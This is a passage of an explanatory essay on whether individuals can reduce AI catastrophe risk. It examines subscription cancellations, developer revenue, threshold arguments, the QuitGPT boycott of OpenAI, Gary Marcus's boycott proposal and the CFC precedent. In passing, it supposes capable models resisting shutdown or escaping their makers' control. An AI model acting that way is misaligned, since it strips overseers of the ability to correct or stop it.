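The search also missed most actions that involve no named tool. When the researchers checked 2,000 random posts that the search had not returned, they found 31 that described an action. At that rate, the search missed about 14,000 such posts, more than four times as many as it found. The study therefore can't show how many people act out of fear of catastrophe. It is better evidence about tools, nearly all of which are for protecting art, blocking scraping or spotting AI-made work.

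Research outside Reddit also finds people acting on nearer harms. Eight of the 15 queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed never use generative AI, and their objections include the exploitation of workers and the loss of human connection in art. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, describes resistance to AI as scattered, local and aimed at specific harms. The climate movement, by contrast, joined many separate concerns into one global cause.

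*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of whoever built, used or regulated an AI system. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-levels, and residents in Indiana and Missouri blocked data centres. Because the paper includes only such cases, it can't show how often people change their own habits instead. But it does help explain why nearer harms get more of a response. The outcome depended partly on how tangible the harm was and whether people could trace it to someone. Someone who fears a catastrophe has no injury to point to yet, whereas a student with an unfair grade can point to both the injury and the body responsible.

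Nearer harms also worry more people. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64 per cent of respondents were concerned about job loss and 27 per cent about rogue AI, the lowest share for any concern. Even so, 27 per cent is a lot of people, and advice written for them, such as *How can average people contribute to AI safety*, rarely includes household actions.

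### Protecting one's own household

Households can protect themselves against many smaller AI harms. For example, a scammer can use AI to clone a young man's voice, then ring his mother and say he has been arrested and needs bail money. The family can agree on a code word in advance and ask for it whenever a caller urgently wants money. This takes five minutes and works even if no other family does it. It protects only that family, since the scammer can ring someone else, but it gives them a good chance of keeping their savings.

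Parents can also keep a young teenager off apps that offer an AI companion, and a patient can check a chatbot's medical advice with a pharmacist. Image cloaking mostly belongs in this group too, since an artist uses it to protect her own work.

Maitra and colleagues object to making users responsible for this kind of protection. They argue that warnings leave customers to deal with faults in the design, citing OpenAI's note that ChatGPT can make mistakes and a warning from Replika, a companion app, that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. This is a good argument against companies offering warnings in place of safer products, but not a reason for families to go without a code word until safer products exist.

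These remedies work because fraud and bad advice reach people one household at a time, so a household can avoid them. A household could not avoid an AI catastrophe in the same way, because it would reach every household.

### Many emitters, few developers

The usual explanation for the difference is that billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. This is incomplete, because a fairly small number of companies also produce most fossil fuels, yet individuals can still take personal actions against climate change. Half of fossil fuel carbon emissions came from 32 companies in 2024 and from 36 a year earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. The figures come from the think tank InfluenceMap, which calculates emissions from the coal, oil, gas and cement each company produces.

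She can take personal actions against climate change because much of what those companies sell reaches people like her, and most of the carbon is released when someone burns the product. The emissions attributed to the 32 companies are largely the same ones attributed to billions of individual emitters, counted at opposite ends of the supply chain, so people can cut them from either end.

With AI, using the product and causing the feared harm are different activities. A frontier developer sells answers from a model it has already trained, while the feared harm comes from building and deploying a more capable one. For personal action, the number of companies matters less than whether the harm happens when ordinary people use the product.

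Two older problems fit this explanation. In the 1970s a few chemical companies made CFCs, the spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Shoppers could still help by not buying the cans, because using them released the gas. Nuclear weapons also have few makers, but households don't use them. People who feared nuclear war could march, lobby or build a shelter, but there was almost nothing they could give up to reduce the risk.

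The small number of frontier developers is still a political advantage, but it may not last. Researchers at GovAI, quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*, argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also prepare to withstand the effects.

The explanation also depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If humans gradually lost control because offices, banks and families handed more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, ordinary use of AI would contribute to the harm. A family that kept making its own decisions would then be doing something closer to cycling to work to cut emissions, although it still couldn't measure the effect.

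If the danger comes instead from a more powerful model, ordinary users still contribute to it slightly by paying for AI. A $20 subscription helps cover a frontier developer's expenses, which include training the next model.

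## What one person changes by not using AI

Someone who stops using AI takes a little revenue from a frontier developer, gives it fewer conversations to train on, makes its growth look slightly weaker to investors, and may persuade a few friends to do the same. Any of these could in principle slow the development of dangerous systems, though the effect of one person is probably tiny.

### What a cancelled subscription costs a developer

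A typical chatbot subscription, such as Anthropic's Claude Pro, costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, according to InterCapital. If a million subscribers cancelled, AI companies would lose $240 million a year in revenue.

Frontier developers earn far more than that. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI brought in $10 billion and Anthropic $16.96 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The gap is smaller than it looks because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. By OpenAI's usual method, its September sales were equivalent to almost $50 billion a year, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. An earlier estimate of nearly $70 billion a year, in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, was higher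 mainly because it tried to count sales as Anthropic does.

Developers also spend heavily on computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which build many of the data centres that AI runs on, plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, though not all of that is for AI.

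| Compared with | Amount | What a million cancellations would be as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, at September's rate | $50 billion a year | 0.5 per cent |
| Anthropic's revenue, at the third quarter's rate | $68 billion a year | 0.4 per cent |
| Anthropic's computing costs, at the first half's rate | $18 billion a year | 1.3 per cent |
| Planned capital spending by the four large companies | $740 billion in 2026 | 0.03 per cent |

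The four companies would spend $240 million in less than three hours. The loss would also be hard to notice amid OpenAI's growth, since a million cancellations would reduce revenue by $60 million a quarter, and the company's quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second quarter and the third.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that consumers and businesses each supply half of its revenue, and that it has more than 100 million subscribers (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). The third quarter's actual sales imply about $20 billion a year from consumers, less than the $25 billion that would be half of $50 billion. The $20 billion works out to roughly $200 a year per subscriber, including advertising revenue, so many subscribers must pay less than $20 a month. If a million average subscribers quit, OpenAI would therefore lose somewhat less than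 $240 million a year.

Consumers matter even less to Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supply 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Franzen reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over a year. Losing even the smallest of these customers would cut revenue as much as over 4,000 cancelled subscriptions.

Someone may therefore withhold more money at work than at home. Business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers an average of just under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If an office worker does without Claude and her employer pays by use, Anthropic could lose up to $900 a year, unless her colleagues use up the budget instead.

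### Whether lost revenue would slow development

Lost revenue lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the developer can't replace the money and responds by spending less on developing more capable models. It could cut its marketing or safety research instead. Its rivals must also not take its customers and the lead in AI development.

Investors can replace a lot of lost revenue. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, by the adjusted figures Dina cites. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), which equals the price of a year of Claude Pro for 339 million people.

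A developer short of money also has reasons to protect its most ambitious work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing Anthropic made before its share sale as putting recursive self-improvement at the centre of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, so that work would probably be among the last things it cut.

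Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply. While chips are scarce, a customer who leaves frees some of them for other customers or for training.

Anthropic's long contracts are the best argument that revenue matters. Many customers can leave quickly, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease costs about $125 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year, and Anthropic warned investors that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. A large enough fall in sales could therefore force cuts. But a year of that one lease costs about as much as 104 million subscriptions bring in in a year.

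### People who use AI for free

Most people who give up ChatGPT have no subscription to cancel. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers.

OpenAI earns some money from free users through advertising. Friar said in early December that ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). At the lower rate, each free user brings in about $1.80 a year, so more than 130 would have to leave to reduce OpenAI's revenue as much as one cancelled $20-a-month subscription.

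Some free users, such as heavy users who see few adverts, probably cost more than that to serve, so OpenAI would save money if they left. Free users still have some value because they may subscribe later, and a large audience helps attract advertisers and investors.

### Weaker growth figures

Investors care about future sales as well as present ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annual revenue. If investors applied the same ratio to $240 million of lost sales, they would value the company at $6 billion less. That drop is still only half a per cent of the valuation, and would have cost OpenAI about $50 million of the $11 billion it had raised so far in that round.

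The effect could be larger if investors noticed the cancellations, took them as a sign that growth was ending, and did not move their money to another frontier developer. One person's cancellation can't produce such a signal alone, but it can contribute to one.

Disappointing figures may not make a developer more cautious. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion in November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target, according to Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*. The shortfall of roughly $12 billion is what 50 million subscribers pay in a year at $20 a month. In early December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to judge the company by revenue rather than by its number of users, and to expect that it would sometimes build first for customers who could pay. This may have had more to do with OpenAI's plan to go public in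 2027 than with the missed target. Either way, OpenAI plans to sell more, and losing a free user matters less to a company that judges itself by revenue.

### Conversations as training data

Developers can use conversations with chatbots to improve their models. Withholding conversations would slow progress only if the developer trains on them, learns something from them that it can't get elsewhere, and doesn't already have enough. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so one person who stops using it removes about a billionth of its conversations.

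People whose only concern is data also don't need to give up the chatbot, because they can usually turn off training on their conversations in the settings. But developers find some of their models' faults by seeing what goes wrong in ordinary use, so withholding conversations might mean that they fix fewer of them.

### What friends and colleagues learn from it

One person's refusal can have a larger effect if other people copy it. Suppose that everyone who cancels persuades, on average, half a person to cancel too. The first cancellation then leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two cancellations and $480 a year. If each person persuaded 0.9 others, the total would be ten cancellations. At one or more, refusal would keep spreading until no willing people were left. Nobody seems to have measured how many others each person persuades to give up AI, but the growth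 in users suggests that the average is well below one.

Friends can't copy a person's refusal to use AI unless they know about it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026. If most people don't use it, friends have no reason to think that someone who doesn't is protesting unless she tells them.

In *I Don’t Want to Interact With Stochastic Parrots* (Dricot, 2026), the writer and lecturer Lionel Dricot publicly says that he will ignore emails written by AI, avoid websites with AI pictures, and walk away from conversations with people who repeat a chatbot's answers. This gives everyone who wants his attention a reason to write for themselves. But his reasons are about thinking, art and reliable software, and he doesn't mention catastrophe, so someone who follows his example may write better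 emails without becoming more worried about superintelligence.

Conspicuously refusing to use AI can also put people off, and Dricot admits that his policy isn't very friendly. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026), a programmer who considers AI an unfolding disaster describes friends and communities falling out over how to respond to it. She finds refusal understandable and thinks it might help a little, but not enough to stop the technology. She also dismisses worries about extinction, so her doubts about refusal don't come from thinking the danger is too great.

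### When many losses matter but one may not

The nurse saves about 1.6 tonnes of emissions, on average, by skipping a transatlantic return flight, because airlines adjust their schedules to demand fairly often. A frontier developer might ignore lost subscriptions until there were enough to threaten a training run.

Some philosophers argue that such thresholds don't weaken the case for acting. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), imagines a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who decline a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 prevents the next order, which saves 25 birds. Declining therefore saves one bird on average. Similarly, if a developer cut its training budget by $240 million for every million subscribers it lost, each cancellation would reduce the budget by an average of $240.

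The main objection is that real suppliers have slack. Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, points out that a shop may throw away unsold meat and order the same amount next time, so a customer's chance of changing the order can be far below one in 25. Frontier developers have a great deal of slack because they have investors' money and are growing fast. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. In the last two rows, the developer shelves a $10 billion training run only if 50 million subscribers leave.

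| Assumption | Chance that one cancellation tips the decision | Average cut in training spending |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts $240 million for each million who leave | 1 in 1 million | $240 |
| Any total from zero to 100 million is equally likely | 1 in 100 million | $100 |
| There is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the total falls between 40 and 60 million | 1 in 20 billion | 50 cents |

The last row is the most realistic of the three if a person expects a million others to cancel rather than tens of millions. It spreads the 1 in 1,000 chance evenly over 20 million possible totals, and her cancellation is decisive at only one of them.

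A defender of the argument can reply that the stakes are enormous. Suppose that shelving the training run would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 1,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. Even if cancelling had only a 1 in 20 billion chance of getting the run shelved, it would be as good as a 1 in 2,500 chance of saving someone's life, which is a large benefit for giving up a chatbot.

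However, this result depends almost entirely on the assumed fall in extinction risk, which nobody can check. Cancelling could even increase the risk if the lost revenue weakened a relatively careful developer and let a reckless one get ahead, and the same calculation would then count against it. A small chance of tipping a decision can be worth taking, but the argument only assumes that cancelling a subscription reduces the risk.

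### Giving up AI to save energy and water

People who give up AI for the environment's sake have a different aim. Their concern is widespread. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects in July 2026, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38 to 60 per cent. The poll did not measure how many people had stopped using AI.

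A single question to a chatbot uses little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app takes 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a microwave uses in one second, and 0.26 millilitres of water. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that year that a ChatGPT query takes 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres. Both estimates come from the developers and cover only ordinary chatbot use. Making a video or running an agent for hours takes far more energy.

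By Google's figures, ten prompts a day use about 0.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity and a litre of water over a year. Google puts the emissions at 0.03 grams per prompt, or about 110 grams a year, but that figure is reduced to reflect the clean power it buys. Even if the true emissions were ten times higher, ten prompts a day would take more than 1,400 years to match the emissions of one transatlantic return flight.

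These estimates have no bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because a model that used less electricity would be no less able to escape its makers' control. Greater efficiency could add to the danger. If a developer halved the energy each task needs, it could run twice as many agents on the same power supply. Limits on building new data centres could restrict the computing power available for training, but a household can't impose such limits by asking AI fewer questions.

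### AI that is hard to avoid

Nobody who uses ordinary services can give up AI completely. People can delete chatbot apps and cancel subscriptions, but AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out.

Some of these features are optional. The arts reporter could choose a search engine that lets her turn off AI answers, and switch off the tool that offers to write her emails. She can't tell her bank to stop using AI to check payments for fraud, and she wouldn't want to receive the spam her email provider filters out. AI is even harder to avoid at work. More than 60 per cent of American AI users say they use it for their jobs, according to MediaPost, and an employee may have little say in which software her employer buys.

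Avoiding AI completely matters less for catastrophic risk than it might seem, because much of this embedded AI, such as spam filters and route planners, is very different from a frontier model and doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence. Avoiding these tools would be a lot of trouble for no benefit. AI answers in a search engine are more relevant to the risk when a frontier developer's model writes them, but Google earns advertising money from a search whether or not the person reads the AI answer at the top, so scrolling past it withholds very little from Google.

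### Using AI in order to understand it

Some people argue that anyone worried about AI should use it. Models improve so fast that a person who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may badly misjudge what today's models can do. Cecile was once sceptical of claims about AI's importance, but says she changed her mind because of what she saw and heard for herself. Someone who has watched an agent write a working program in an afternoon may also explain the danger better to a friend or a legislator than someone who has only read about it.

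People who prefer not to use AI can reply that talking to a chatbot shows little about the dangers they fear. A helpful answer about a train timetable doesn't show whether a more capable model would resist shutdown, and developers test their strongest systems before the public can use them. Reports from outside evaluators are a better source on shutdown resistance and unreleased systems, and people can read them without a chatbot account. Regular use can also make a person dependent on AI. Dricot warns that people who let it write for them get worse at expressing themselves, and says his own students do better without it.

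The two sides are arguing partly about different amounts of use. Someone can learn a good deal by spending a few afternoons with a free account, giving the model tasks from her own job and checking the results. That pays the developer almost nothing, and she can delete the account afterwards. Years of subscription payments are much harder to justify as research, unless she is using the model to study the risk.

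## What boycotts of AI products can and cannot do

A boycott can work even if it costs the company very little money. Companies give way mostly because press coverage damages their reputation, so a public boycott is more likely to work than the same number of people quietly cancelling. But a boycott reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe only if its demand relates to that risk and the people who leave one frontier developer don't move to another.

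### How boycotts put pressure on companies

Boycott organisers usually aim to cut a company's sales, but "the typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," says management professor Brayden King in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. He found that media attention matters more than the number of people who sign a petition.

King studied 133 boycotts, launched between 1990 and 2005, that were covered by five national newspapers. According to the Kellogg School of Management, where he teaches, the targets' share prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after the announcement. If the boycott lasted, they fell by another 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. About a quarter of boycotts with national coverage won concessions, according to Commetric (2020), which advises companies on public relations. The success rate for all boycotts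 is probably much lower, because most never reach a national newspaper.

King (2011) found that continued press coverage of a boycott added to the disruption of the company's market, but that this disruption had only a slight effect on later coverage. More recent evidence from social media also links publicity to financial damage. Graphika's *From Consumers to Culture Wars* reviewed 30 campaigns against American companies and found that they usually damaged the company's reputation, but typically caused financial damage only when they stayed prominent or accounts with large audiences took them up.

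A damaged reputation can hurt a company in other ways. Boycott researchers writing in Fortune (2016) found that a boycott can reduce a company's government contracts. It may also unsettle staff by showing unhappy employees that outsiders share their objections. This should matter more to a frontier developer than to a cereal maker, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. There is less evidence for the effect on staff than for the effect on share prices.

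Companies can also repair their image without changing the practice people object to. McDonnell and King's *Keeping Up Appearances* found that boycotted companies increased their socially responsible activities to protect their image. An AI company could do the same by funding a safety institute while still training the model that prompted the boycott.

### What makes a company give way

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King's analysis of boycotts from the same period, found that a company is more likely to concede when the boycott gets a lot of coverage, and that coverage has a stronger effect if the company's reputation was already falling. A company that people already despise has less to lose, and King says in TriplePundit (2017) that the best targets are "companies with good reputations that are on the decline".

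It also helps if the boycotters are the company's customers. The right-wing website Breitbart called a boycott of the cereal company Kellogg in 2016, but Kellogg's sales were strongest in the liberal Northeast, where few people were likely to answer Breitbart's call. The fitness company SoulCycle was more exposed in 2019, when the chair of its parent company planned a fundraiser for Donald Trump. Its mostly liberal clientele organised a boycott, and purchases that August compared badly with the year before, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*

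A boycott can even raise sales if it provokes a "buycott", in which supporters buy more of the product. This happened to the food company Goya in 2020 after its chief executive praised Trump. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes research that found the buycott far outweighed the boycott. Sales rose by 22 per cent, but the increase disappeared within three weeks, according to ThePrint.

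Boycotts need a specific goal and work better when substitutes are easy to find, according to Shortform's podcast summary *How Boycotts Work (Or Do They?)*. Bud Light's sales fell 28 per cent during a boycott because drinkers could pick up another beer from the same shelf.

ChatGPT meets several of these conditions. *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, an opinion piece in the Irish Examiner, points out that cancelling takes about ten seconds, whereas people who left Facebook lost touch with their groups and gave up their photos. It also says that ChatGPT's market share had fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in a year.

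### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT began in early 2026 as an objection to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers say they expected the donations to be a huge story. They told their friends and then posted on Instagram, where their first post got 20 million views.

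Immigration enforcement was another early grievance. The use of a résumé-screening system powered by an OpenAI model at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was the last straw for some people, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. But QuitGPT's demand was still about political donations. On an early version of its website, it promised to stop pushing the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

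The QuitGPT campaign grew much faster after a dispute over military AI at the end of February. Anthropic had sought guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that Anthropic refused to give way, even though it risked losing a $200 million contract. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting the public at risk for profit, and protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on 3 March. The campaign now also demands that OpenAI bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

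OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the contract included "technical safeguards" against abuse, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The organisers say he later admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly. If so, the pressure had some effect, although employees and the press may have applied as much of it as customers did. Such an admission wouldn't meet the organisers' demands, and they told Psst.org that they would continue until OpenAI had verifiably done so.

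### What the campaign's totals count

QuitGPT's claimed support rose from 700,000 in February, as reported by Futurism, to 1.5 million on 2 March, more than 2.5 million later that week, and 4.5 million by the time of the Psst.org interview. According to a footnote on QuitGPT's website, the total covers anyone who "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org", so someone who shared a post and kept paying OpenAI counts as much as someone who cancelled.

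Far fewer people cancelled. Early in the campaign, TechRadar reported about 17,000 pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would. The organisers later estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, which is fewer than one in twenty of the 4.5 million. Psst.org did not verify the estimate, and its introduction to the interview wrongly says that more than four million people cancelled.

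The organisers also say that these cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so this figure can only be an estimate of how much less investors would pay for the company with 200,000 fewer subscribers.

### What happened to ChatGPT's users

App data show a real but brief reaction to the Pentagon deal. Lee (2026), of the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that on Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent from the previous day, and one-star reviews rose 775 per cent. The organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600 per cent, about twice Lee's figure.

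A large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve a small share of users. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but it was only 2 per cent lower than the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. Uninstalling the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

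The longer record shows no visible loss of users. On 27 February, just as the Pentagon dispute broke, OpenAI published *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, as PPC Land (2026) reports. On 31 July, OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, and on 29 September its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The later totals may be slightly inflated by comparison, because the July figure covers all of OpenAI's products, according to CTV News. Paying subscribers also grew, from more than 50 million in February to more than 100 million in December, though only the December figure includes business plans, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

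ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott. It gained 200 million weekly users in the six months before the end of February, but took five months to add the next 100 million. However, OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025, so it had already missed that target when QuitGPT began. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) attributes the slowdown to competition from Google and Anthropic. Even if all 4.5 million of QuitGPT's supporters had left, they would have been half a per cent of ChatGPT's users, too few to show in totals that OpenAI rounds to the nearest 100 million.

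The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* suggests a much higher target. In an experiment on how groups change their habits, a determined minority had no effect until it reached a quarter of the group, and then everyone else followed. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in February was 225 million people. That is probably the wrong threshold for a boycott, because people don't all need to use the same chatbot, and a company may concede long before it loses a quarter of its customers.

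### Customers who switch to another developer

Many of the people who left ChatGPT in late February seem to have moved to Anthropic's Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and the most popular app on all phones by Monday. That Monday, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions had risen 28 per cent on Friday and another 25 per cent on Saturday.

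The boycott doesn't explain all of Claude's rise. According to Lee's figures, Claude was 124th in Apple's American app rankings on 28 January, and most of its climb came before the last week of February. Its gains were also large partly because it started small. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users at the time.

QuitGPT counts switching to another chatbot as a success. It recommends Claude and Google's Gemini, along with several smaller services that it says offer more privacy or are open source, and its organisers told Psst.org that they are "not an anti-AI movement". Someone who objects to Brockman's donations can withdraw her support from OpenAI and still use a chatbot by switching to Claude.

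Switching achieves much less for someone who fears an AI catastrophe, because her money still goes to a frontier developer. To reduce total demand, she would have to stop using chatbots, or use one whose revenue doesn't fund frontier research.

Losing customers can also make developers compete harder. In July 2026, when many businesses were turning to cheaper models, including Chinese ones, OpenAI cut the price of its low-cost Luna model by 80 per cent, CTV News reports. OpenAI was responding to prices rather than a boycott, but a developer could also cut prices in response to a boycott, which would lead people to use more AI.

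The best reply to this objection is that rewarding one developer's conduct can change how the others behave. Anthropic put a large contract at risk, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". If customers had ignored this, its rivals would have learned that acting on principle only loses a company money. Instead they saw people leave OpenAI within a day. QuitGPT similarly argues that making an example of ChatGPT would lead other chief executives to think twice.

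Switching to a competitor could work, but companies learn only from the conduct that customers reward. OpenAI could see that many people dislike mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it had no reason to conclude that they wanted it to train new models more slowly. A developer could win these customers by turning down a military contract while continuing to pursue recursive self-improvement. To reduce the risk of catastrophe by switching, customers would have to reward conduct that affects that risk, such as delaying a model until outside evaluators have tested it, and tell both companies why they switched.

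Institutions may be better placed than individuals to press AI developers on safety, because they can write conditions into a contract. One supporter of QuitGPT gathered 500 signatures on a petition for the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. A university could instead make its next contract depend on the developer's safety record.

### Gary Marcus's case for a wider boycott

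The day after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott of generative AI over the risk of catastrophe. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that frontier developers admit to doing something incredibly dangerous, have no serious plan for the risks and never got the public's consent.

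He demands a pause in building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He wants companies to stop giving such systems internet access until there are better technical and political answers. He doesn't want a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, and would end the boycott if the developers got "their house in order".

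Marcus thinks human extinction is unlikely because people are too widespread, diverse and resilient for machines to wipe them all out. He worries more about pathogens designed with AI, wars started or escalated by AI-made disinformation, and cyberattacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He believes today's systems are dangerous because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever. Someone who expects a far higher chance of extinction could still join his boycott, but might want it to continue after he was ready to end it. Fixing the models' baffling mistakes would resolve much of his complaint, but a reliable and far more capable system could still frighten someone who fears superintelligence.

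He describes the boycott as a "last but possibly necessary resort". He testified to the US Senate three and a half years earlier and came away optimistic, but nothing substantial has since come to a vote. He would still prefer the government to act, but he expects that it won't, so he supports a boycott.

Marcus expects the objection that China would carry on. The political commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin had written that day that it was "meaningless" for the United States to regulate itself while China advanced. Marcus answers that it is time to make a deal with China. He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson's point that developers who justify building something dangerous by saying China will build it anyway had better be very sure that it will.

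A deal with China would answer the objection, but only governments can negotiate one, and Marcus has lost faith in his own. American consumers also have little influence over Chinese developers, and some businesses that leave OpenAI may move to Chinese models. At most, a boycott could make a deal more attractive to American companies, which might accept limits more readily if their Chinese rivals faced the same ones.

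His boycott is easier to join than one that covers all AI, because he objects only to systems built on large language models and considers ordinary search engines and route planners safe.

Marcus's boycott also avoids the switching problem, because it covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini alike, but this makes it harder to win. QuitGPT can ask users to switch chatbots, whereas Marcus asks them to give up something they may use every day. His boycott is neither narrow nor easy, while the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, whom QuitGPT's organisers quote, says the most effective consumer boycotts are both. Each developer can also say that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a rival.

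Nobody seems to have measured how many people took up his proposal. OpenAI reported its figure of 1.2 billion weekly users 20 days after he published it, so there was no obvious exodus. In October Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling company Verb, said that all people who call themselves anti-AI are using it, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since some artists, for example, refuse to use it, but he is probably right that many critics of AI use it anyway. Those critics would be the natural recruits for a boycott.

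### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Consumers have helped bring about regulation of a global danger before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the CFCs in spray cans could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Newspapers and television reported the warning, and many Americans stopped buying sprays. This was years before anyone discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, while the chemical industry was still disputing the science.

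In 1975, the household products company S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed a ban. Federal agencies banned most CFC sprays nationwide from 1978. Scientists and environmental groups had also pressed for a ban, so the boycott wasn't the only cause. But many shoppers and manufacturers had already switched to alternatives, so a ban threatened fewer businesses.

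The biggest difference between boycotting CFCs and boycotting AI is the alternatives available to consumers. A roll-on deodorant releases no CFCs, so every shopper who switched to one slightly reduced the danger. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is closer to a shopper who buys a different brand of CFC spray. S.C. Johnson could also give up CFCs and keep selling furniture polish, because it sold household products and only bought the gas. A frontier developer sells the models themselves, so it would have to give up part of its main business.

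Regulators also had an easier task. They could name the chemicals and test whether a can contained them, whereas there is no agreed test for "incorrigible AI".

Even in this favourable case, the refusal to buy sprays wasn't enough to end the use of CFCs. Manufacturers kept using them in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and world production recovered during the 1980s. It took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to begin phasing them out worldwide.

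### A checklist for judging an AI boycott

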